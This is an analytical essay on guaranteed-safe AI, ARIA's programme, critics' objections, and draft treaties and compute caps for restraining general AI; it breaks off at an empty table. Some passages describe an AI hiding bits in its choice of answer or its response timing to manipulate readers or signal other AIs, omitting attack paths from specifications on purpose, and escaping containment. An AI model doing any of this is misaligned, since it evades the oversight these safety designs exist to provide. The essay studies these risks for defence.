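Dalrymple called his model, a race between two players who each move once, the simplest possible one. In practice, several companies and at least two governments matter. Suppose a player has four rivals who decide independently, and a single defector is enough to spoil the agreement. To be 57% sure that all four will choose safe, the player has to be about 87% sure of each. With nine rivals, the figure is 94%. Rivals do not decide independently, and a joint announcement could raise confidence in all of them at once, but each extra developer still gives the others another reason to race.

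The model also gives both players the same estimate of the accident risk. If one instead believed the risk was 50% and the other 10%, the optimist would gain by choosing mainstream whatever the other did. The pessimist, if it understood this, would also choose mainstream, because racing yields 0.28 and being careful alone yields 0.08. One player's confidence is then enough to make both race, even though the other believes the race has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe.

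Dalrymple made a similar point in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He said coordination would be easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was at least 50%, but there is no common knowledge of a risk nearly that high. His own estimate of the chance of doom had dropped below 5%, partly because he thought recent AI systems were showing better values. That estimate covers more than the accident risk in his model, but a player who put the accident risk at 5% would gain about 0.28 by defecting from a safe agreement, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt. Ammann, his successor at ARIA, has since described timely international consensus on gatekeepers as less likely.

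Secrecy also makes assurance harder, since certificates do not reveal hidden projects. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding one, a clean report would raise a player's confidence in its rival from 50% to about 53%, which is too little to justify cooperating in the basic stag hunt.

Dalrymple also kept the accident risk of mainstream AI at 50% however hard the players race, whereas teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model take less care when a rival is close. If competition makes mainstream AI more dangerous, two racing players would each get less than 0.28, which makes the agreement more valuable to both. The added danger does little to reduce the temptation to break the agreement, because a player racing alone has no close rival and can be more careful.

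Real players can also change their minds during the ten years. On Dalrymple's figures, the agreement gets easier to keep as time passes, because the players have less time left to hold back. Halfway through, α for the time left is 0.81, and cooperation is an equilibrium at an accident risk of about 20% instead of 34%. But outside research could undo this improvement if it makes mainstream AI seem safer by then, because racing would become more tempting just as the verified system nears completion.

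Repeated moves also let the players punish each other without a court. Suppose the accident risk is 10% and one player defects. If the other notices at once and starts racing too, the defector can expect only about 0.50, less than the 0.66 it would have received by keeping its word. Even with a head start, a player gains by defecting only if its chance of winning exceeds about 70%. Petrie and colleagues report a similar threshold of 75% from their own model of a hardware agreement.

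Fast detection could therefore largely replace formal penalties, even when mainstream AI seems fairly safe. But the threat to resume the race is credible only if the honest player can do so quickly. It would need to keep chips, staff and perhaps a half-finished unverified system in reserve, and its rival would have to trust it not to use them first.

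## 2024–2025: Critics say guarantees do not bind those who refuse them

In Dalrymple's game, verified AI is an option with known drawbacks that either rival can choose. Critics doubted that many developers would find it worth choosing, and asked what it could do about those who didn't. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson compared the plans with the formal methods engineers use today and found the promises far too strong. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar case in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a program-testing tool with about a million users, and is not hostile to formal methods.

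Ammann, then the technical specialist on ARIA's programme, answered both in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Hatfield-Dodds, Omohundro and others continued the argument in the comments.

### Too little of the valuable work

Hatfield-Dodds is happy for people to use verified software wherever it works best. He objects to offering it as a substitute for general AI, because he expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit programs at the tasks it does well. Developers will keep using unverified AI for those tasks, and somebody will still have to deal with its risks.

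He also thinks an AI that only answers questions is too easy to turn into an agent. A user can ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, then run the commands, report the result and ask again. A few lines of code can repeat this indefinitely.

Ammann accepts much of this. She thinks guaranteed-safe AI suits fields with settled science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains. It is less suited to problems that depend on what particular people do, and she doesn't consider it a promising way to build a safe chatbot, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. She argues that many narrow applications add up. Each certificate covers one use, but teams could apply the same certification process to a grid, then a port, then a factory. That would give the approach a wide reach, though only across work that has a specification.

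Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for today's verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, and prefers designs that don't require anyone to verify the model. One of them, the black-box simplex architecture, has a backup controller like the one in the grid example. At each step, a checker tests whether the backup could still rescue the system two steps later. If it could not, the backup takes over at once. The powerful controller can be completely opaque, which should help certified systems keep up with uncertified ones. But this works only where engineers can say which states are recoverable, and nobody can do that for a conversation with a very persuasive AI.

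Ammann had said that her approach was meant for AI systems that might be unsafe to talk to because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis asked her how anyone would write that specification. The commenter said that if the plan amounted to "don't build such AIs", its supporters should say so. If the plan was to use them only for tasks with a provably unique answer, the commenter asked what fraction of valuable work that was.

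The uniqueness condition comes from Ammann's defence against hidden messages. If a task has 1,024 acceptable answers, an AI that picks one can encode ten bits in its choice, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and might use them to manipulate a reader or signal to another AI. If it has to prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can choose only whether to give the answer, which is one bit. Another commenter reasoned that if human psychology can withstand N bits from a hostile mind, people can safely use the AI N times. But nobody knows N, and an AI could leak extra bits through how long it takes to reply.

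Nobody in the discussion estimated the fraction. The nearest to an estimate is Dalrymple's later figure of 5–12% of GDP, for tasks with only one correct answer. It implies that the strict version of the plan would leave out about nine tenths of the economy. In his game, two rivals who trust each other might still cooperate on those terms, but a developer outside the agreement would have most of the market to itself.

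Tegmark had more or less said in 2023 that the plan amounts to not building unverified general AI. He proposed making general AI illegal unless it had quantitative safety bounds, much as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. His proposal openly relies on the law to restrain developers.

Hatfield-Dodds complained in the comments that advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when they discuss feasibility, but about the urgent need for guarantees on near-future AI when they discuss importance. He acknowledged that different people often made the two arguments. His complaint applies fairly to much of the literature, though less so to Ammann, who says plainly that the approach does not solve all of AI risk.

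### Matching the proof to the machine

Even if a verified system is good enough to use, outsiders have to know that it is the one running. Dickson imagines a DNA synthesiser sold with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. A buyer could check the proof's logic on a computer. But the proof describes a design, so the buyer would also have to confirm that every wire and transistor matches it, with no defects or back doors. That would take the full design documents and the means to dismantle the machine, and such access could help someone find weaknesses to exploit.

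The customer of an online chatbot is in a worse position because they have no machine to inspect. Dickson concludes that any guarantee about a real system would need intensive, continuous physical inspection, and he doubts that the leading AI companies would agree to it.

Ammann proposes that tamper-resistant hardware, such as flexHEG, confirm with a signature which system it is running. She concedes that people would then have to trust the hardware. In her revised thesis for ARIA, she still treats the problem as open in 2026. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, would help, but she thinks adapting them to systems this large needs further work.

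She also argues that certificates are worth this trouble because they help parties who distrust each other. Test results help them less. If a government reports that its model did not show a dangerous ability in testing, its rival must either take its word or ask to see sensitive details of the model and the tests.

Dickson's objection makes this more expensive but not unworkable, since governments that have agreed to inspections can pay for them. But nobody can compel a developer who never agreed to produce a certificate, and without one it is hard to tell whether the developer is hiding something dangerous or just didn't want the expense.

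### Threats from outside

Dickson thinks formal methods fail where the danger is greatest, because the worst threats are the hardest to model. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which had two billion atoms and was chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. If nobody can offer guarantees about DNA or drones, Dickson sees even less hope of a guarantee against a general AI that escapes human control.

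Ammann replies that a guarantee doesn't need a precise prediction. A virus has to enter a cell before it can infect anyone, so a checker could simulate whether each pairing of a viral protein with a human cell-surface protein would let the virus in. Each simulation would cover a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. A virus with 30 proteins and a cell surface with 3,000 would require 90,000 small simulations, which is a lot of computation but far less than simulating a body would take. A sequence would pass only if no pair let the virus in. The test would be cautious and reject some useful gene therapies.

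Ammann is right that a cautious overestimate can replace an exact forecast, and Dickson set the plans a harder task than necessary. But Ammann's test checks one pair of proteins at a time, so it could miss herpesviruses, which enter cells using several proteins together. It also does not cover Dickson's example of someone using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence straight into human DNA, which doesn't require a virus that can enter cells by itself.

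Omohundro described a much simpler rule in his comment. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the synthesiser would refuse everything else. Engineers could prove that a machine follows such a list without modelling any biology. The drawback is that researchers would need the board's approval for each new sequence.

Ammann would use her test as the first stage of what she calls a "civilisational immune system". Laboratories would flag every DNA fragment that might help something enter human cells and design an antibody against each one. Synthesisers would not make any fragment without a known antibody. Hospitals could make the antibodies on the spot, and a monitoring network would read the genetic material in environmental samples to detect outbreaks early. She admits that this is beyond current abilities and offers it mainly as an illustration.

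### How much restraint defence can replace

An antibody protects a patient no matter who made the virus, and verified software protects a hospital's network whether or not the attacker has signed an agreement. Locks on DNA synthesisers still require restraint, because nearly every machine needs one, but only from the companies that make and sell the equipment. That should be easier to arrange than restraint by every AI developer.

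In its 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA explains why verified software could be an unusually strong defence. Today defenders have to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. But an attack over a network works by making code do something its designers did not intend. If a proof shows that the code can never leave its specification, this kind of attack has no flaw to exploit. In HACMS, the DARPA project that Dalrymple cited in support of flexHEG, software built this way withstood expert attackers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

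ARIA limits the claim to attacks made purely through code, which it estimates account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Perfect software would therefore leave 60–70% of the cost if it ran everywhere, and 80–85% if it ran in half of all systems, even if attackers did not change their methods. Attackers could still trick people into granting access, exploit badly configured systems and tamper with supplies. Dickson makes a similar point about the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal methods on the landing software, but software accounts for only about a fifth of a Mars mission's risk of failure.

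ARIA's percentages describe ordinary losses, mostly from crime, and a catastrophic attack on a power grid might depend more on software flaws. But Ammann fears that highly capable AI will be good at tricking people. An attacker with such an AI could bypass the verified software by persuading an employee to give them access.

Proofs have also been slow to produce. The team that verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about 27 person-years on 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, ten million lines would take 29,000 person-years. AI is changing this quickly. In a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications that ARIA cites, general-purpose language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. But those tasks came with a specification, which most old software doesn't have,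 and writing one is often the hard part.

The benefit of defence depends on how many dangerous projects it faces. Dewey calculated a 36% chance of surviving 20 projects if each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The table uses the same calculation to compare fewer projects (restraint) with a lower risk from each (defence). The figures are illustrative.

| Dangerous projects | Chance that each causes a catastrophe | Chance that none does |
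|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 36% |
| 20 | 1% | 82% |
| 4 | 5% | 81% |
| 4 | 1% | 96% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% |

Making defence five times better does about as much good as cutting the number of projects to a fifth, so defence can substitute for restraint up to a point. But without restraint, the number of projects grows as the technology gets cheaper, and by the hundredth project the benefit of the better defence is gone. Defenders would have to improve as fast as dangerous AI spread. The calculation also favours defenders by assuming that attackers don't learn from each other's failures.

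Omohundro's comment suggests the number could grow quickly. He says governments can restrain dangerous AI more easily if it needs enormous data centres, but recent small models with strong mathematical abilities made him think that even a model on a phone might do harm. He therefore considers hardened infrastructure essential. That possibility also makes the last row of the table more plausible.

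Better security could also support restraint. One sceptic in the comments agreed that fixing the world's software would be excellent but did not think it was really an AI safety agenda. Another participant replied that none of the top AI laboratories was close to being able to stop a determined state from stealing its models. A developer achieves very little by stopping work on a model if a thief continues with a copy. Verified software at the laboratories would make that theft harder.

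### A guardrail that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, whom ARIA had named scientific director of its programme, proposed a different kind of safeguard with his colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would include estimates of uncertainty.

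One use of a Scientist AI would be as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks it if the probability is too high. Suppose three theories fit the evidence, with weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, and they put the chance of serious harm at zero, 1% and 30%. The overall estimate is

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 3.2%

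so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action. A verifier of the kind Dalrymple wanted would ignore the weights and use the worst figure, 30%.

Unlike the verifier, which produces a proof, the Scientist AI produces an estimate that is only as good as its theories and their weights. But it could supervise a general-purpose agent in fields where nobody can write a specification, which account for most of what Ammann gives up. This makes it a useful answer to the complaint about coverage.

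The guardrail does less about developers who refuse to use it. Bengio and his colleagues meant it for agents that people might build despite the risks, but whoever runs such an agent still has to install it. They hoped their arguments would lead researchers, developers and policymakers to favour the safer path. A developer who is unconvinced or in too much of a hurry can leave the guardrail off. Hatfield-Dodds's loop is a danger here too, because someone with a copy of a Scientist AI could keep asking it which action would best achieve a goal.

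### ARIA changes course

Ammann argued better than her critics in several exchanges, but a working example would have settled more of the dispute. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose a bet. Another participant thought this unfair because the position paper was less than a year old, its supporters had promised no major results in 2024, and projects that ARIA and others were funding would test the agenda.

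The University of Oxford reported in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) that nine British teams were working on the first of these by April 2025. For the next, much larger stage, ARIA planned to give £18m to a single organization for the machine-learning half of the programme. ARIA pictured a "secure production facility" that would keep frontier AI contained and use it to make narrower applications with mathematical guarantees. It first funded up to five teams to write full proposals over three and a half months.

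ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's interview of 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said he had thought it more likely than not that no team would deserve the money. The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he predicted, and he now thought the abilities he wanted to pay for would soon arrive without his funding. When he mentioned this to colleagues shortly before applications closed, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple hadn't realized this was possible, and quickly agreed.

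| Part of the programme | Original plan | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical tools | Modelling languages and proof checkers, mainly for control of physical systems | Wider scope, with the £18m from the machine-learning part |
| Machine learning | £18m for one non-profit organization | Cancelled in late 2025 |
| First demonstrations | Nine teams | Continuing to their planned end |
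| Second round of demonstrations | Physical systems such as energy networks | Dropped in 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | No separate part | Eight projects, £22m |

Between that interview and May 2026, Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser and Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before it began, took over as director, a change ARIA announced on its programme page. Kathleen Fisher became ARIA's chief executive in the same period. She had led HACMS, which probably helped the case for cybersecurity.

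The purpose changed as well as the budget. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 aims to make society more resilient and no longer counts on the consensus about gatekeepers that Dalrymple had hoped for. ARIA has in effect moved from a plan that needed other developers to hold back towards one that does some good even if they don't.

ARIA has also moved closer to what Dickson recommended. He argued that proofs work on systems of symbols, such as software, and not on the physical world. ARIA gives other reasons for starting with software, including the urgency of the threat and the faster feedback, and it hopes to return to physical systems as the tools improve. But nobody has shown that Dickson's doubts about grids were wrong, and ARIA has dropped the round of projects that might have done so.

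The first demonstrations have yielded at most a modest result. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their work, and identified the most promising uses for verified AI. According to ARIA, the team is now building and testing tools with companies. Dalrymple had hoped that at least one organization would keep a verified system in everyday use, but ARIA has not announced one.

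The cybersecurity projects are too new to judge. ARIA invited proposals on 20 May 2026, offering £20m for three to six teams of builders and one team of attackers, and eventually backed eight projects. They include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. The builders are to spend six weeks writing and verifying a piece of software. The attackers then have a week to break it, and everyone spends another week reviewing the outcome before choosing a harder target. The start date was 1 September, so the first attack reports were due in the second half of October. ARIA has also been taking further proposals since 4 September and reviews them every quarter.

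Including attackers is sensible because, as ARIA acknowledges, a specification may be incomplete, the builders may overlook a real line of attack, and assumptions about the underlying layers may fail. For example, a compiler bug can turn correct source code into a vulnerable program. The processor's behaviour is usually specified only in hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that come to light when two manufacturers interpret them differently.

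### Depending on the models it fears

ARIA's new plan relies more heavily on frontier AI than the old one did. Fleets of AI agents are to write software and search for proofs, and the whole schedule depends on them getting better at it. The programme is also a response to that progress. In the spring of 2026, ARIA recounts, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

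Dickson had predicted a version of this problem. He accepted that AI would help with proofs but thought modelling and specification were harder. Experts had already spent millions of hours on them, so adding more expert-level minds might not change much. He expected major help only from superintelligence, which would be too late. Ammann expected useful help much sooner, from assistants that suggest parts of a model and look for counterexamples, in the way coding assistants already helped programmers. AI has since progressed at least as fast as she hoped on proofs and programming, but there is less evidence about its progress in modelling the physical world.

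A small checker can reject an untrusted AI's bad proofs, but it can't check whether the specification is right. If an AI helps write the specification and leaves out a line of attack, by mistake or on purpose, every later proof can be valid and the system still unsafe. In early 2025, Ammann proposed training narrow assistants for this work and having human experts audit the models. But when agents produce more in an hour than people can read in months, the audit becomes the weak point, and part of ARIA's research is now on how to direct human attention to the most important decisions.

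In the revised thesis, Ammann admits that how much the programme can get from AI depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. She lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". The programme was meant to provide safety without trusting the AI, but it now requires at least some trust, which has to come from the developers' own alignment work.

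In the November interview, Dalrymple said that ARIA would release its tools openly so that AI companies could use them to train the next generation of models. He called this a win-win, since a model that is better at proofs makes the tools more valuable. The tools may also improve the training, because a proof has to hold in every case, whereas a model can learn to cheat a test. But companies may end up with a more capable general model, and nothing obliges them to put it behind a gatekeeper.

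This seems a reasonable bargain for a £59m programme, which could hardly slow the leading companies by refusing to help them. It would be a poor argument against restraint, because existing models can already find many proofs, and defenders could keep using them if governments stopped companies from training more capable ones. Each proof would stay valid until someone changed the software or found a flaw in its assumptions, while attackers would be working with models that had stopped improving. A pause would delay better tools but give defenders time to use the ones they have.

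## 2025–2026: Draft treaties to hold general AI back

ARIA never had the power to stop anyone from building unverified general AI, and Dalrymple's plans did not explain how governments could do it. Other groups have since proposed ways to do it, ranging from a national licence for large training runs to a treaty with fifteen articles.

In 2008, MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky preferred a single well-funded project to any plan that needed most governments to cooperate. By November 2025, the institute's technical governance team was drafting a treaty for those governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, that might last for decades, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believed the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged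 that the political will did not exist.

### The MIRI draft, clause by clause

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that could act only if both agreed. A technical body under the council would run the inspections. Its director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. Other countries could join and make suggestions, but they would have no vote on amendments unless the council admitted them as members.

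| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP; needs approval between 10²² and 10²⁴; free below that |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Register of those chips | Due within 120 days, then updated at least every 90 days |
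| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice, and approval |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Access within 24 hours; at most 20 inspections per country per year |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice |

The ban on training starts slightly below the scale of good models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computing and leave a margin for error. Anyone who exceeded the limits without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

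A developer planning a training run between the two thresholds would have to give the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the computing required. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list, because an unfamiliar method might be a sign of forbidden research.

The chip rules would mostly let owners keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely. Inspectors would watch through cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so limiting a data centre to slow cables would prevent large training runs while still letting it serve customers.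 If inspectors still could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table extends their calculation to larger clusters and adds their judgement of how hard each would be to find.

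| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Perhaps quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Legal without monitoring |

Occasional visits to a large data centre would therefore be almost useless, so the draft requires continuous monitoring. Hidden clusters of about a thousand chips are a harder problem, because they might escape notice and could still finish a forbidden run in under two weeks. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they considered dangerous, so one such run would probably not be a catastrophe, but whoever was hiding the cluster could keep training.

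The draft also restricts research on better ways to train general AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Inspectors would interview researchers, follow changes in their employment and place auditors in some organizations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. As a precedent for the employment checks, the draft cites a centre founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. These measures might control research that needs big teams and big computers. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware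 could explore a different approach to AI, and those people would be much harder to find.

### What happens to a cheat

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection, demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. But the council acts only by consensus. This is a serious weakness because the agreement is designed mainly for the United States and China, and either could veto an inspection of its own site.

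Scher and colleagues partly make up for it by letting each power run its own intelligence effort with full access to the technical body's data. Any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could also act alone to sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. That member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the others would agree not to retaliate against a measured attack.

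The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The threat of attack could deter a small country, but if China or the United States broke the agreement, an attack on its data centres could start a nuclear war. Between those two, the more believable threat is that the side that kept the agreement would resume the AI race.

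The draft needs a penalty of this kind. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade leaders to stop, and they call the incentive to cheat illusory. But that incentive disappears only if leaders consider extinction far worse than winning is good. On Dalrymple's main figures, a 10% accident risk makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, so inspections alone would not be enough.

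A country leaving the treaty would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters during its 12-month notice period, and others could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues recognize that such terms can fail, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the treaty text.

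The agreement has no end date. Possible conditions for lifting the halt include a research field with years of success at alignment, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under worldwide supervision. The list doesn't include a mathematical guarantee. Proofs could help persuade experts, but a decade of grid controllers working safely would be little evidence of whether a superintelligence was safe.

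### How long a compute cap lasts

A compute cap becomes less restrictive as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. This is an average, and progress has been uneven. Ho and colleagues attribute a 7.2-fold saving, or almost two years of progress at the average rate, to one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models.

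The next table is a calculation, not a forecast, of how quickly a fixed cap would weaken at the threefold rate. It includes two faster rates to show how much the answer depends on the rate.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time until a fixed cap permits ten times the effective training | Time until one H100 does the work of 16 | Improvement after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 2.5 years | About 59,000 times |
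| 6 times | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | About 60 million times |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1 year | About 1.1 trillion times |

The ten-year column matters because Dalrymple's main example gives verified AI ten years to finish its work. A cap left unchanged for those ten years would stop protecting anyone long before they were over. Governments could keep lowering it, but at the threefold rate they would have to monitor single chips within three years and ordinary home computers some time after that. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

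This is why they restrict research, although they say such bans are normally a bad idea. To keep a fixed cap from loosening more than tenfold over ten years, the ban would have to hold improvement to about 26% a year, compared with 200% at the threefold rate. That would be hard to enforce through interviews and employment records. The cap itself should help slow progress, since researchers often need large experiments to test ideas, and past rates came from a period when computing grew quickly. Nobody knows how much progress would slow without that growth.

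The draft controls training much more tightly than the use of finished models, on the view that the models existing in August 2025 could not do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. It warns that if companies train dangerous models before the agreement starts, inspectors will also have to supervise what those models do. Given the security flaws that Claude models were finding by 2026, a halt that began now would start with much more capable models than the draft was written for.

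### Models that nobody can recall

A cap also comes too late for models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released. The draft limits how much anyone can retrain these models instead of trying to recall the copies, which is why its ceiling for older models is a tenth of the ceiling for new ones.

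By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. A small group could therefore retrain an open model up to that ceiling in ten weeks, and then exceed it, without being monitored. Better algorithms would shorten the time needed.

How much AI capability would already be public when a treaty is signed depends on how far open models trail the leading ones. According to the draft, if the United States had paused alone in 2025, the nearest Chinese company would have caught up in around six months. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models, so six months is also a rough guide to the open-model lag, though the lag could be longer for abilities that companies keep to themselves. If that is about right, a treaty signed in January would leave people free to download models that can do most of what the leading models could do the previous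 summer.

### Tool AI behind closed gates

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would restrict AI systems by kind, not by size alone. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he worries most about systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable. He wants to block their development and keep building what he calls tool AI, which people can control.

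A bidding program in an auction is autonomous, but it is neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is extremely capable but narrow. Aguirre considers such systems the least worrying. Systems that combine two of the three properties need careful management, and full general AI, which has all three, is held back. Companies could also combine several limited components into a general and capable system while people supervise how the parts work together. This resembles Drexler's services and has the same weakness, since somebody may let the combined system run without that supervision.

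Aguirre gives verified AI a larger role than the MIRI team does. In his chapter *Engineering the future*, people make the important decisions, and any system that acts by itself must come with a guarantee that limits what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a numerical probability that something will happen and a reason to believe it, which is close to Dalrymple and his colleagues' definition. He also wants governments to fund a national programme on formal verification, hardware controls and secure software, as an alternative to a race for general AI.

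He calls the verification work very ambitious, and does not claim that proofs could hold back general AI without legal limits. Compute caps would still keep companies from building superintelligence, and strict limits on open release would stop people from removing a powerful model's safeguards. Without those release limits, a developer could take a system with a guarantee, remove the part the guarantee depended on, and release the rest.

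### A licence instead of a halt

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the campaign group ControlAI, is a proposal that a single country could adopt. It would turn the country's AI safety institute into a regulator with the power to refuse a licence, shut down a model or prosecute a developer.

A company would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training altogether. Data centres capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of 100 H100s, would also need a licence. A centre just below that speed would take more than three years to reach the training threshold, so the two limits fit together well, at least until algorithms improve. Anyone who built a product on a licensed model would need another licence, which would be granted automatically unless the product made the model significantly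 more capable.

Some prohibitions would apply to AI models of any size. Nobody would be allowed to build one that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, escapes from its assigned environment, or improves other AI systems. Developers would also need a safety case, a robust argument that an AI will not use its dangerous abilities. These rules would help cover small models that fall below a compute threshold. But a regulator might discover a forbidden ability only after someone had created it, whereas it can measure computing before a training run starts.

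### Plan A: a ceiling that rises

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to slow AI down without stopping it for decades. The project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story about what governments ought to do. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the argument as saying that people can't stave off superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

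Under the deal, called Plan A, the two governments would take joint control of new chips, track down existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side's auditors could inspect, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a personal account by someone who helped write the scenario. The team estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the whole world would stop training new models while the governments negotiated.

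Training would then resume under a shared limit on capability. Both governments would raise it at the same rate, and companies would still train and sell the models. The limit would stop rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of AI systems at that level would then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

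The MIRI team considers it an irresponsible gamble to rely on early general AI to solve alignment, because weak systems may not be able to do it and systems strong enough may already be unsafe. The planners at the AI Futures Project answer that they would contain the systems until they could trust them, and that a very long halt is also a gamble. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, describes a breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated danger than secret projects.

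If a country had the equivalent of a million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be 15,000 hidden chips, enough to break the MIRI draft's training limit in about 19 hours. As Scher and colleagues note in their own draft, the absolute number of hidden chips is what matters, and their share of the total can be misleading. The Plan A team calculates that a hidden project would take more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, but this depends on algorithms improving slowly. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 1.5% of the chips could match the original output of all of them in under four years.

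A hidden project would find it harder to get ahead under Plan A than under a full halt, because legal AI would keep improving instead of stopping for years. But Plan A would require the leading companies to publish their algorithms, which would help the hidden project keep up. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for publishing on the grounds that "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Publishing would also give companies less reason to hunt for breakthroughs, since they could not keep them to themselves. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would ban publishing the same work.

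Plan A also needs a way to decide what is scary. A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, complains that the plan has a lot of detail on making computing visible but no decision procedures. This matters more for Plan A than for a halt like the MIRI draft, where the existing limits stay in place if the council deadlocks. Under Plan A, the two governments have to agree again every time they want to raise the ceiling. Each agreement depends on a judgement about safety that experts may dispute, and each government suspects that the other would gain more from the next step.

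### Where a certified system would stand

The four designs treat guaranteed-safe AI quite differently.

| Design | Verified system for one narrow use | What a certificate would change |
|---|---|---|
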